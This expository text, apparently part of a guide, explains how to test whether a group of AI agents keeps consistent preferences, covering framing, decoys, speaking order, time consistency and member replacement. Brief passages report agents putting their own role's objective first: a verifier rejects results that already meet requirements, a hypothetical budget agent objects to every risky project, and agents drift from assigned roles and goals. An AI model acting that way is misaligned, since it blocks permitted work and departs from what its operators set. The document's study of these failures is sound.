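A group of agents can turn down every losing trade and still change its answer when somebody rephrases the question. The charity's staff might phrase the question in terms of patients treated and then in terms of patients turned away, add a fourth project to the list, or send the question to a different agent. None of this changes the clinic, the well or the school, so a group with one ranking should choose the same project each time, unless it prefers the fourth.

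A tester can check each kind of change separately. To test wording, the tester describes the same options to the group in two ways. To test the menu, the tester offers two options, then offers them again with an inferior third, which psychologists call a *decoy*. To test the point of contact, the tester puts the question to the group through a different member or changes the order in which the agents speak. Answers vary between runs, so each version needs many runs, each starting from a cleared memory. Running one version in two separate batches also helps, because the difference between the batches shows how much results can differ by chance.

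### The same options in different words

Two descriptions that look equivalent may differ in some situation that their writer forgot, so a tester should list every situation that could arise and confirm that both descriptions give the same outcome in each. For example, "600 of 1,000 patients treated" and "400 of 1,000 left untreated" match only if the reader takes the numbers as exact. A reader who takes the first to mean "at least 600" will see it as a better outcome than the second.

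In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine a vote between A and B, worded in two ways. In the first wording, every living human must choose, anyone who picks A survives, and those who pick B die if less than half of people pick B. In the second, those who pick B die if more than half pick A, and everyone survives if more than half pick B. Each model answered each wording 20 times, each time in a new session. The models chose B in 70 of 1,640 answers to the first wording (4.3 percent) and 1,128 of 1,640 to the second (68.8 percent). Every family chose B more often under the second wording. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went only from 25 to 35 percent, a difference that chance could explain.

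The two wordings are not quite equivalent, although Wang and Zhang call them logically equivalent and their table of outcomes shows the same survivors in every case. If exactly half choose each option, the first wording spares everyone and the second doesn't cover the case, but a perfect tie among billions of voters hardly matters. The more important difference is that only the first wording requires everybody to vote. If 45 percent pick B, 40 percent pick A and the rest abstain, those who picked B die under the first wording, while the second gives no outcome.

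A more serious difficulty is that the right choice depends on what other people will do. A is always safe for the person choosing it, and if everyone picks A, nobody dies. The reason to pick B is to protect others who pick it, which makes sense only if enough people are likely to pick B. The second wording mentions that everyone can survive by choosing B, so a model may reasonably expect more people to choose B after reading it. A voter who assumes that everyone else reads the same text could therefore answer A to the first wording and B to the second without contradicting itself. The 64.5-point gap is strong evidence that wording changes these models' answers, but weaker evidence that their preferences are inconsistent. A choice between two projects whose results don't depend on anyone else's vote would avoid the problem.

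The models that reasoned before answering seem to have been less affected by the wording. Where the output included visible reasoning, the share choosing B rose from 0.3 percent under the first wording to 25.4 percent under the second. Without it, the share rose from 5.4 to 81.1 percent. Wang and Zhang treat this as exploratory, and the two sets of answers may come from different mixtures of models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

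These models never communicated, so the experiment did not test a collective in the sense used here. Wang and Zhang hypothesize that isolation strengthens framing effects because the agents can't correct each other, but the experiment included no communicating groups for comparison. Their figures are best used as a baseline for how much framing changes the members' answers before the group discusses or combines them.

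### How voting changes a framing effect

Suppose each of nine agents chooses the clinic with probability 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under another, and that they vote independently. The clinic wins when at least five of them choose it, which has probability

Σ C(9,k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 5 to 9,

where C(9,k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of nine. The result is about 0.73. Under the other wording it is about 0.27. A 20-point framing effect in each member has become a 47-point effect in the group, although no agent influenced another.

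Voting can also hide an effect of the same size. The table shows how often the clinic wins under each pair of wordings as the group grows.

| Agents voting | Members at 0.6 and 0.4 | Members at 0.9 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.90 and 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.68 and 0.32 | 0.99 and 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 1.00 and 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.85 and 0.15 | 1.00 and 0.98 |

In the right-hand column a majority favours the clinic under both wordings, so a large group picks it almost every time and appears unaffected by framing. The 20-point effect may return if a tester then switches the same agents to a lead-agent system. The figures assume independent votes. If five copies of one model always vote alike, the group's framing effect is as large as one member's.

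*Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) gives a related calculation for lotteries that works equally well for wordings. Suppose 30 percent of agents choose the clinic under both wordings, 30 percent choose the school under both, and 40 percent choose the clinic under the first and the school under the second. The tester draws three agents at random and has them vote by majority. Under the first wording, the school wins only if at least two of the three always choose it, which has probability 0.216. Under the second, the clinic wins only if at least two always choose it, which also has probability 0.216. No group can meet both conditions, so in the remaining 56.8 percent of groups the vote switches with the wording. Most groups are therefore inconsistent, even though most agents are consistent. In a group with one agent of each type,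 for example, the agent that switches has the deciding vote under both wordings.

Groups can also be more consistent than their members when agents switch in opposite directions. If 40 percent of agents always choose the clinic, 30 percent switch from clinic to school and 30 percent switch from school to clinic, then 60 percent of agents are inconsistent, but only 43.2 percent of groups are. A group's score on a framing test therefore means little without its members' scores.

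### Separating the vote from the discussion

Baillon and colleagues call a change that the voting rule produces by itself an *aggregation effect*. A *communication effect* is a change that comes from the members' discussion. To tell the two apart, a tester can record what each member would choose alone, calculate the result of a vote on those choices, and compare that result with the group's actual decision.

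The experiment involved 156 students in 52 groups of three. Each student first chose between lotteries alone. Then 21 groups decided by majority, 18 had to decide unanimously, and the members of the other 13 continued alone as a control. Finally, everyone chose alone again. An effect that persists in this last stage suggests that the discussion changed somebody's mind.

One task had a right answer that was hard to see. The students chose between two lotteries like these:

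| | €35 | €30 | €10 | €5 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 20% | 5% | | 15% | 60% |
| Lottery B | 25% | | 10% | 5% | 60% |

B is A with the €30 prize raised to €35 and two-thirds of the €5 prizes raised to €10, so B is better regardless of one's attitude to risk. But someone who looks at the prizes and ignores the probabilities sees €35, €30 and €5 in A and €35, €10 and €5 in B, and picks A. The percentage of choices that went to the better lottery was as follows.

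| Group | Alone at first | Simulated majority vote | Second stage | Alone at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.6 | 33.8 | 48.7 (alone) | 55.9 |
| Majority | 42.9 | 41.9 | 63.8 (together) | 62.2 |
| Unanimity | 31.5 | 22.2 | 48.9 (together) | 50.4 |

Most students chose the worse lottery at first, so voting on their original choices would have made the results slightly or considerably worse. The groups that talked did much better than these simulated votes. Baillon and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to aggregation, which is hard to reconcile with the simulated votes. The control group also improved with practice, so some of the gain was learning. The remaining gain was concentrated in the nearly 40 percent of groups where somebody explained why one lottery was better, and the other groups did no better than the control group. After hearing the explanation, the rest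 of the group kept choosing well on their own.

Discussion helped much less with questions of taste. One of these was the *common ratio* problem, devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. In a version with invented round numbers, people choose between €30 for certain and an 80 percent chance of €40, and then between a 25 percent chance of €30 and a 20 percent chance of €40. The second pair has the same prizes as the first, but every chance of winning is divided by four. According to expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, that division should not change which gamble is better. But many people take the safe option in the first pair and the risky one in the second.

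At the start of the experiment, 41 percent of the students' pairs of choices showed this pattern. When students decided in groups, the share rose to 56 percent under majority rule and 59 percent under unanimity. It fell back to 43 and 50 percent, respectively, when they then chose alone. The simulated votes showed much the same rise, so the extra inconsistency came from the voting. In another task based on Allais's work, deciding together did not change how consistent people were overall.

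This finding fits with older work. Baillon and colleagues cite three studies in which groups violated expected utility about as often as individuals did. One of them, *Are groups more (or less) consistent than individuals?*, is a 1999 experiment by John Bone, John Hey and John Suckling in which pairs of people decided together. An experiment with pairs can't separate the effect of majority rule from that of unanimity, because two people have a majority only when they agree.

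The charity's agents would be choosing between a clinic and a well, which is more a question of taste than a choice between lotteries with a right answer. If they behaved like the students, discussion would do little to remove a framing effect, and the vote might enlarge it. Language models may not behave like the students, though, and groups of them do shift their answers to moral dilemmas after talking. The three-stage design is easier to run with agents than with people, because the tester can start each stage with fresh copies that haven't seen the questions, so any improvement can't be due to practice. But to test whether discussion has a lasting effect, the tester must let the copies in the last stage remember it.

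### Adding an inferior option

A decoy works best when it is worse than one of the original options in some respect and better in none, but has some advantage over the other option. Suppose the choice is between a clinic, which treats more people, and a well, which costs less to maintain. The decoy could be a second well that serves the same villages as the first and costs slightly more to maintain, but still less than the clinic. Nobody has a reason to choose the second well, but its presence might make the first look like a bargain.

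Researchers use two standards to decide whether a decoy has changed a preference. *Regularity* requires that adding an option never raise an existing option's share of choices. The *constant-ratio rule* requires that the ratio between two options' shares stay the same whatever else is on the menu.

Suppose a group chooses the clinic in 50 percent of runs and the well in 50 percent. When the second well is also on the menu as a decoy, the group chooses the clinic in 30 percent of runs, the first well in 60 percent and the decoy in 10 percent. The first well's share has risen, which breaks regularity. The ratio of clinic to first well has gone from 1:1 to 1:2, which breaks the constant-ratio rule. If that rule had held and the decoy had still taken 10 percent, the clinic and the first well would have received 45 percent each.

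The constant-ratio rule is the stricter of the two. If the ratios between existing options' shares stay fixed, adding an option cannot raise any of those shares, so regularity must also hold. But a consistent chooser can break the constant-ratio rule. Suppose a group favours a clinic in half of its runs and a well in the other half, and a second, equally good clinic is added. The runs that favour clinics now split evenly between the two, so each clinic gets 25% of the choices and the well still gets 50%. The ratio of the first clinic to the well has changed from 1:1 to 1:2, although the preference between clinics and wells is the same in every run.

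This objection doesn't apply to regularity. A chooser with a fixed ranking takes the highest-ranked option available. Adding an option can displace the current favourite, but it can't make another existing option the top choice. This is true of every ranking, so it is true of any mixture of rankings. A group that breaks regularity therefore fails the mixture model from the cycle tests, even if its pairwise choices contain no cycle. The example's ten-point rise is about the smallest that a modest test can detect. It is only 1.4 standard errors with 100 runs per menu, and 2.9 with 400.

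An aggregation rule can produce a decoy effect even when no member's preferences change. In the earlier Borda count example, the well beat the clinic only while the school was on the list. The school was a decoy because every agent ranked it below the well, but two of the five ranked it above the clinic. Adding it raised the well's share from 0 to 100 percent, although no agent changed its ranking of the other two options. Counting only first choices avoids this, because no agent ranks the school first, but similar options can then split the vote. If four of seven agents want a clinic and three want a well, and two of the four switch to a second, equally good clinic, the well wins with three votes. To find the source of a decoy effect, the tester can record each agent's private ranking under both menus. If the rankings of the original options stay the same while the group's choice changes,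 the voting rule is responsible.

### Ant colonies and decoys

Biologists have run the decoy test on both colonies and single ants of the genus *Temnothorax*. When a colony's nest breaks, scouts look for a new one, and once enough of them gather at the same site, they carry the rest of the colony there. A single ant can also choose between nests, so researchers can give colonies and single ants the same choice.

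In *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, Edwards and Pratt (2009) tested whether adding a decoy nest changes how ant colonies choose between two others. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes the set-up. Nest A had a dark interior, which ants like, but a large entrance that is hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but a bright interior. The 26 colonies divided about equally between them. Adding decoys, such as a nest similar to B but even brighter inside, didn't change the colonies' choices. Honeybees and hummingbirds, by contrast, can shift their preference between two equally attractive sources of nectar when a worse third one appears.

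A null result from 26 colonies rules out only large shifts. If each colony counts once per menu, a share near one half has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a decoy effect of that size.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, then gave the same difficult choice to intact colonies and to isolated ants. The isolated ants switched their preference between the two nests depending on which decoy they had met, while the colonies kept the same preference with and without it. This is stronger evidence than the colony result alone because it shows that the decoys could sway these ants. Sasaki and Pratt stress that the colonies suppressed systematic errors rather than simply averaging out random ones. A majority vote among agents who all lean the same way would have strengthened such errors.

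The explanation seems to be that most ants in a colony never compare nests. A scout usually knows only one site, and she recruits more readily to a good nest than to a poor one. Her recruits do the same, so support builds faster for the better site. A decoy works by changing how another option looks in comparison, so it can't affect an ant who has seen only one nest. A lone ant has to visit several nests and compare them, so a decoy can affect her choice.

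Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, looked for signs of this in decision times. If a chooser compares options directly, deciding should take longer with two options than with one. If each option builds up support separately and the first to reach a threshold wins, deciding should be faster on average with two, because either one may reach the threshold early. Lone ants took longer with two nests than with one, while colonies were faster with two. The evidence is only suggestive, because both differences were only just significant (p = 0.04) and some of each model's finer predictions failed.

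Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014) ran a more direct test in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*. They glued a radio tag to every worker in six ant colonies and fitted the new nests with automatic doors. Once an ant had entered one nest, the door of the other would no longer open for her, so no ant could compare the two. The colonies still chose as well as they did when the doors let every ant in, and the median decision time was 38 minutes in both conditions. All three colonies whose new nests were far apart picked the good one in both conditions. When the nests were close together, most colonies split between them, with or without the restriction.

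But even with the doors open, only 13 of the 115 active ants visited both nests. The restriction therefore prevented very little comparison, which makes the experiment a weaker test than it first appears. The low number also supports the view that the colonies didn't depend on comparison. Ants that had found the poor nest and couldn't enter the good one kept searching, as one would expect if each ant judged nests against its own standard. In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, a modelling study, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) argue that the colonies' choices can be explained by a rule under which each ant accepts a nest that is good enough and otherwise keeps looking.

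Members with even simpler responses can achieve the same result if their standards differ. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, consider units that can answer only yes or no. Because some units accept worse options than others do, a better option gets more yes answers, and a majority decision selects it.

One could build a group of AI agents on this plan. Each agent sees only one project and answers whether it meets a standard written in the agent's instructions. The system then funds the project with the highest proportion of yeses. A decoy can't change how an agent judges another project, because the agent never sees the decoy. Adding a decoy can still affect the result, though, because five agents spread over three projects give a noisier count for each than five spread over two, and extra noise tends to help the weaker of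 the original projects. To prevent that, the tester has to add agents whenever the menu grows. The design also keeps agents from comparing projects, so an agent that sees only the clinic can't point out that the well would serve the same people for less money.

Isolated ants are also an odd baseline. Sasaki and colleagues note that a worker rarely makes such a decision alone in nature, so some of the lone ants' mistakes may come from the unnatural situation. An AI agent may similarly do badly alone if its instructions assume it has colleagues. Colonies also don't always do better than lone ants. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) mentions earlier work in which colonies did better than individuals on a hard perceptual task but worse on an easy one. Recruitment helps a colony detect small differences, but it can also commit the colony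 to an early mistake.

### When members follow one another

Having no central decision-maker is not enough to prevent the decoy effect. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) found that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single huge cell without a brain, chooses inconsistently. In one result, described in Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved slime moulds choosing between two foods picked the one they preferred much more often when a third food, worse than both, was also available. This breaks regularity. The slime mould isn't a group of separate organisms, so the comparison with ants is loose.

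Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, offer an explanation that covers both species. In their model, individuals join options over time and leave them at a fixed rate. The more support an option has relative to its rivals, the more new support it attracts. When individuals join at a low rate, the group always settles into the same state, with a small majority for the best option. Above a critical joining rate, the group can settle into any of several stable states, including some in which most of its members back a worse option. The outcome then depends on which options happened to gain support early.

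The critical rate rises with the number of options, and the group decides best near that rate. So a rate that is ideal for two options is wrong for three, and adding an option can change the group's preferences even if no agent compares it with anything. In one case with three options, 36 percent supported the best and 32 percent supported each of the others. At another setting, 96 percent chose the best. A rate suited to four options can also do badly with two, so removing an inferior option can make the group's choice worse.

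Nicolis and colleagues suggest that slime moulds are prone to decoys because their feedback is strong. A tube that carries more flow grows thicker and so carries even more. Ants recruit one at a time, which gives weaker feedback, and in the model a group with weak enough feedback has only one stable state however many options there are. This is a plausible explanation of the difference rather than a measurement, and it simplifies ant recruitment, which speeds up sharply once a nest has enough visitors. Nicolis and colleagues also question whether "irrational" is the right word for a side effect of a mechanism that usually produces quick and accurate decisions.

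AI agents have this kind of feedback whenever they read each other's messages before answering and tend to join the larger side. A tester can vary its strength by showing the agents a running count of support, showing them only the arguments, or collecting their ballots before they see either. If a decoy changes the group's choice only when the count is visible, the change probably comes from the feedback rather than from the agents' views of the projects.

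### Asking a different agent first

Feedback also makes the order of speakers matter. Suppose that two of the charity's five agents privately prefer the clinic and three prefer the school. They vote aloud in turn, each for the project it prefers unless the other is already ahead by two or more, in which case it votes for that project instead. If the two clinic agents speak first, the other three hear a lead of at least two and join them, so the group is unanimous for the clinic. If two school agents speak first, it is unanimous for the school. In all other orders the school wins, because the clinic never leads by two and so all three school agents vote for the school.

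If the speaking order is random, the two clinic agents come first one time in ten. A tester who pools the results would see the school win 90 percent of the time and might call that a fairly stable preference. A tester who always starts with the two clinic agents would see a perfectly stable preference for the clinic. Neither would learn from these results that the choice depends entirely on who speaks first. The rule is invented, but real systems may follow something like it. One reason to expect this is that small models followed the first line of argument in legal debates.

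Five agents can speak in 120 possible orders, which is too many to test with adequate repeats. Starting from any order and repeatedly moving the first speaker to the end gives five orders that put every agent in every position once. Each agent then follows the same neighbour in every order except the one where it speaks first, so it makes sense to add a second set of five that starts from an order not in the first set. With 100 runs per order, a 20-point difference between two orders is about 2.8 standard errors. At 20 model calls per answer, one set of five orders takes 10,000 calls for each pair of projects. It therefore makes sense to test the close pairs first, since speaking order is unlikely to change the choice on a pair where all five agents privately agree.

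The order of the options needs its own check, since the single models that ranked moral violations were sensitive to it. If the first speaker always sees the clinic listed first, the tester can't separate the effect of option order from that of speaking order. Testing each speaking order with each order of the options solves this but doubles the number of runs.

Users of a deployed system may also reach it through different agents. For example, one staff member might send a question to the agent that handles budgets while another sends the same question to the agent that handles health, and each agent passes it on to the rest. The answers could differ for at least three reasons. The agent that received the question may have reworded it, which makes the result a framing effect. It may have given its view first and influenced the others. Or the group may have reached the same decision both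 times, but the two agents reported it differently.

The tester can separate these by changing one thing at a time. Sending every agent the user's exact words removes the rewording, and fixing the speaking order regardless of who received the question removes the head start. To check the reporting, the tester saves one finished discussion and asks each of the five agents what the group decided. If all five give different accounts, users can't learn the group's choice by asking a member, even if the group's ballots are consistent.

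A difference between points of contact isn't always a fault. If only the health agent has read the clinic's accounts, and it mentions them only when a user writes to it directly, the group chooses with less information when the user writes to another agent. A single person could also change their mind on being reminded of a document they had forgotten. The tester should therefore repeat the comparison after giving all five agents the same documents. If the answer still depends on whom the user wrote to, missing information doesn't explain the difference.

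## Testing whether preferences hold over time

In January the charity's five agents decide that June's donation will go to the clinic. By June they may have handled hundreds of other requests, and a newer model may have replaced one of them. The payment is also due immediately instead of months away. If the agents then prefer the well, any of these changes could be the reason, or it could be chance. "Stable preferences" can mean four different things, and each needs its own test.

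| Meaning of "stable" | What the tester changes | What happens to memory |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer to a repeated question | Nothing, apart from the randomness of each run | Cleared before every run |
| The same answer later in a long run | How much work the agents have already done | Left on, with a cleared copy for comparison |
| A plan kept when its date arrives | The date on which the agents choose | Tested with and without a record of the plan |
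| The same preferences after members are replaced | One or more agents | Private memory and shared records varied separately |

A group can do well on a test of repeatability and badly on a test of whether it keeps its plans. For example, it might always plan to wait and always give in when the date comes.

### Repeated questions and long runs

The repeated runs in a cycle test already provide the data to measure the first kind of stability. If a group chooses the clinic over the well with probability p, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 82 percent when p is 0.9 but only 52 percent when p is 0.6, so low agreement on a close pair is expected. Turning down the randomness setting doesn't guarantee identical answers. *STALE* (2026) points out that answers to an unchanged prompt can differ because of how the provider's servers process and batch requests.

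Small inconsistencies in individual agents' preferences add up. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes six agents choosing which coalitions to join. When a comparison was repeated, an agent gave the same preference 86 percent of the time for critical decisions and 98 percent for easy ones. If decisions are independent, the chance that five critical and ten easy decisions are all consistent is 0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰, or about 38 percent.

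The tester also has to say which part of an answer must stay the same between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reran single agents from six models on identical tasks and scored the similarity of their actions from 0 to 1. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order (0.87), but the details they entered varied more (0.69). The charity's group might likewise choose the clinic every time but propose different sums.

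To test whether preferences change during a long run, the tester can save the whole system after, say, 0, 50 and 200 tasks, put the pairwise questions to copies of each saved state, and then discard the copies. The original run has no memory of the test, so the test can't influence its later answers. Copies of one saved state all share the same history, so the tester also needs several separate long runs.

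When the answers change, two comparisons help find the cause. If clearing the agents' memory restores the original answers, the accumulated context was responsible. If unrelated text of the same length has the same effect as the real tasks, the length of the context matters more than its content. A change that appears only after the agents have read the clinic's accounts is probably learning, and a stability test should not penalize it.

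Groups also change their answers within a single discussion. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 3,211 multi-round debates that ended in a wrong answer, most with three, five or seven agents. In 834 (26 percent), the group kept switching or splitting between answers without settling on the evidence, which they call oscillating consensus. In 790 (25 percent), the answer changed over the rounds for no clear reason, which they call answer drift. A debate could count as both.

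These are shares of failed debates, so they don't measure how often groups are unstable overall. The researchers also examined 500 debates that ended correctly and found oscillation in 14.4 percent, against 28.7 percent of failures on comparable tasks. The true gap may be smaller, because a language model labelled the errors and its instructions differed between the two sets. Putting a supervisor in charge reduced oscillation but not the overall failure rate.

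Most of the debates lasted five rounds or fewer and concerned questions with right answers, but some of the measures would also suit questions of preference. To predict errors, Pitre and colleagues counted how often an agent returned to an answer it had dropped, how often the majority changed, and how many agents still held their first answer. The charity's tester can compute all three if the system saves the agents' ballots after every round.

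Evidence on longer runs comes mostly from single agents. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models drifted from the user's instructions in long conversations, but the drift levelled off and reminders of the goal reduced it. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents told to maximize a fictional hedge fund's profits mostly kept to that goal under pressure, though many still drifted when the researchers manipulated the agents' context.

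According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent may put its own role's objective above the whole system's goal, as when a verifier rejects results that already meet the requirements. This can also make a group's choices drift. If the charity's budget agent began to object to every project with any financial risk, the group could move towards choosing the well even though nobody's view of clinics had changed. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash departed from their assigned roles in nine of ten runs. In five of those nine, the shift began only at the second task, so a single check at the start would have missed it. Agents running on GPT-4o mini kept their roles in all ten runs.

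*Agent Drift* (2026) studies multi-agent systems over extended interactions and links drift to worse performance. However, it covers only systems built on the older GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, and it describes its explanation of the causes as partly speculative. Nobody seems to have tracked whether a group's ranking of options changes over a long run.

### Why a group may break its own plans

A group can also reverse a decision because of how it weighs the present against the future, even if its members remember everything and never change their minds. Economists measure patience with a *discount factor*, the value of a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now. A chooser with a constant factor of 0.9 per year values treating ten patients next year as much as treating nine this year, and the passage of time alone never reverses its choices.

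Suppose the charity can treat 10 patients in one year or 14 patients a year later. Agent 1 has a discount factor of 0.9, Agent 2 has one of 0.5, and the group averages their values.

| Option | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 patients this year | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| 14 patients next year | 12.6 | 7 | 9.8 |
| 10 patients next year | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 14 patients in two years | 11.34 | 3.5 | **7.42** |

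Agent 1 always prefers to wait for the 14, and Agent 2 never does. But the group chooses the 10 when it is available immediately, and the 14 when both options are a year further away. If the group plans this year to wait for the 14, and next year averages the agents' values again in the same way, it will abandon the plan and take the 10.

The reversal happens because distant benefits shrink faster for Agent 2, so its preferences have less effect on choices about the distant future. Between this year and the next, the group's effective discount factor is 0.70. For the next two year-to-year steps it is 0.76 and 0.81, and it keeps rising towards Agent 1's 0.9. Waiting a year for 14 instead of taking 10 is worthwhile only when the factor is above 10/14, about 0.71. Economists call this combination of impatience about the present and patience about the future *present bias*.

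Jackson and Yariv prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (working paper 2011, journal version 2015) that if members' discount factors differ at all, every non-dictatorial way of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences is time-inconsistent.

Jackson and Yariv's proof starts from a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a time-consistent group, as they define it, must have one constant discount factor of its own. Suppose the charity's group adopts 0.7, halfway between its members' factors of 0.9 and 0.5. It then considers a change of plan that treats 47 more patients this year, 140 fewer next year and 100 more the year after. Agent 1 values the change at 47 − 126 + 81 = 2, and Agent 2 values it at 47 − 70 + 25 = 2, so both want it. The group values it at 47 − 98 + 49 = −2 and rejects it. Jackson and Yariv show that one can construct such a plan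 whenever the group's factor differs from every member's. If the factor matches one member's, the group must follow that member's preferences entirely.

The conflict can arise only when there are at least three dates. If each option delivers a single benefit on a single date, a group that uses the average discount factor is consistent and never overrules a unanimous view. A tester who asks only about "10 now or 14 later" would therefore miss the fault in the group with the factor of 0.7. To find it, the tester would have to offer plans spread over three years.

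A group that votes won't reverse a choice if none of its members ever do, but its votes on plans can cycle. Suppose three agents with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 vote on two proposals to change an existing plan. Proposal B changes the number of patients by +1, −6 and +6 over three years, and proposal C changes it by +2, −6 and +3. The first agent cares only about this year, so it ranks C first, then B, then the existing plan. The second ranks the existing plan first, then C, then B, and the third ranks B first, then the existing plan, then C. So B beats the existing plan, C beats B, and the existing plan beats C. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting among three or more members always allows such cycles if no majority shares a discount factor and the possible plans are unrestricted. A tester should expect a group that averages scores to break its plans and a group that votes to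 cycle.

They also ran a laboratory experiment, published as *Present bias and collective dynamic choice in the lab?* (2014). Each of 60 participants acted as a planner, choosing between payments to three other people whose discount factors the experimenters had set. In one pair of choices, the planner could give the group 105 tokens now or 160 a period later, and then faced the same choice with both options postponed by a period. With discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9 for the two members affected, the sooner option had the higher total value in the first choice, and the later option in the second. Three quarters of the planners were present-biased, and only one was time-consistent. Nobody had to wait, because the tokens only stood for dates. This kept the participants' own impatience out of the results, but it also meant that no planner had to stick to a plan over time.

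### A group that keeps its plans

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that this notion of time consistency combines separate properties. Three questions to the charity's agents can tell them apart:

- **Question A**, this year: 10 patients this year, or 14 next year?
- **Question B**, also this year: 10 patients next year, or 14 the year after?
- **Question C**, next year: the same two options as in B, one of which is now immediate.

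*Stationarity* requires the same choice in A and B. *Time consistency*, in Millner and Heal's sense, requires the same choice in B and C, since a plan that was best should still be best when its date arrives. *Time invariance* requires the same choice in A and C, so that the group chooses between "now" and "in a year" the same way whatever the calendar date. Any two of these properties imply the third.

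| How the group decides | A | B | C | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights every year | 10 | 14 | 10 | Time invariance only |
| Weights that shift each year | 10 | 14 | 14 | Time consistency only |
| Agent 1 alone | 14 | 14 | 14 | All three |

The second group keeps its plan by changing how much each agent counts. Every year it multiplies each agent's weight by that agent's discount factor, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. After one year, Agent 1 has 64 percent of the weight and Agent 2 has 36 percent. The 14 patients are then worth about 10.6 to the group, so it still prefers to wait. A group that gives weight to both members can therefore be time-consistent, provided that its preferences may change with the calendar date. However, the impatient agent, Agent 2, loses its influence and has about 0.3 percent of the weight after ten years.

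Whether that is fair depends on the situation, and Millner and Heal compare two. In the first, a planner divides an inherited fortune equally between twin sisters. One spends her share quickly and the other saves. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner would ignore the past and divide what is left equally again, taking money from the saver. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this wrong, and so to favour time consistency. In the second, a country's citizens decide in each generation how much oil to extract. The people who made the earlier plans are gone, and each generation weighs its own members' opinions afresh, so time invariance is a more realistic description.

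Five AI agents that stay in place for years are like the twins, while a system whose operator regularly replaces its agents is more like the succession of generations. To shift its weights over time, the group also needs a record of when it began. If the tester clears that record between questions B and C, the group will go back to equal weights and break its plan.

Millner and Heal point out that Jackson and Yariv's planners answered only questions like A and B, so their answers are evidence against stationarity but show little about whether planners keep their plans. They also cite a study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues. The study strongly rejected a model with one discount factor and fixed weights for all household members, but found considerable support for weights that shift in the way time consistency requires.

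For the charity's agents, the tester should first put the three questions to each agent alone, because an agent that reverses its own choices would make the group's reversals hard to interpret. Question C is set at the later date. The tester can wait until then, which risks a change of model, or can restore the saved system and tell the agents that a year has passed, which is quicker but works only if they treat the new date as real. Either way, the options and the information about them must stay the same. Half of the runs should include a record of the earlier plan. If the group keeps its plan only when it can see that record, it may be honouring a commitment even though its preferences have changed.

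### Groups of people choosing over time

Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013), in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, ran an experiment of this kind on people. They recruited 60 participants at the University of Rennes, put them in twelve groups of five, and held three sessions four weeks apart. At each session, participants stated how much money on an earlier date they would value the same as €100 four weeks later. The groups did the same for €500, to be shared equally. Before each group decision, members saw one another's figures in four straw polls. Then they voted, and the median figure became the group's answer. The researchers repeated questions about the same calendar dates at later sessions, so they could test whether answers about those dates changed between sessions as well as whether answers depended on the delay.

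Groups were more patient and more consistent than individuals. In 81 percent of group decisions, the group wanted the full €500 even on the earlier date, so it didn't discount the delay at all. The same was true of 42 percent of individual decisions. Individuals showed statistically significant departures from time consistency on one of the two measures, and groups on neither. The researchers also simulated a planner who combined the members' individual answers, and that planner was inconsistent too. The groups' consistency therefore seems to have come from the polls and voting rather than from combining their members' preferences.

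This is weaker evidence that groups are consistent than it looks. With twelve groups, a test can detect only large departures from consistency, and the individuals' departures were only a few percent. Most groups also settled on the simple answer of not discounting, and a group that always gives this answer is bound to be consistent. Once two members favoured it in the first poll, the rest often followed, although more than half of the final decisions were more patient than the members' own answers. Groups of language models may settle on a simple answer even more readily, since they tend to converge more than people do. A tester can give the agents clearly different discount factors in their instructions and check before and after the discussion that they hold them. Otherwise the group may pass only because its members stopped disagreeing.

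### Replacing the members

Operators often change the models in their systems. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) lists some common reasons: an organization changes provider, installs a new version, or sends each question to whichever model is cheap and available. The charity's specification treats a new model version as a new collective, but the charity will still want to know whether the new group makes the same choices as the old one.

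Replacing an agent can mean changing its model, its instructions, its memory or all three. In the system described in *Relic* (2026), a replacement starts with an empty private memory and workspace and none of its predecessor's commitments, but takes over the same role, and the group's shared work can remain. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) separates the effects of instructions and memory by swapping two agents' instructions while each keeps its memory, and by swapping their memories while each keeps its instructions. The researchers caution that the results come from only two pairs of agents in one simulated world, but the design suits a preference test. If the charity's health agent stops favouring the clinic when it loses its memory, and the group changes its choice as a result, the group's preference depended on something the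 agent had read or been told.

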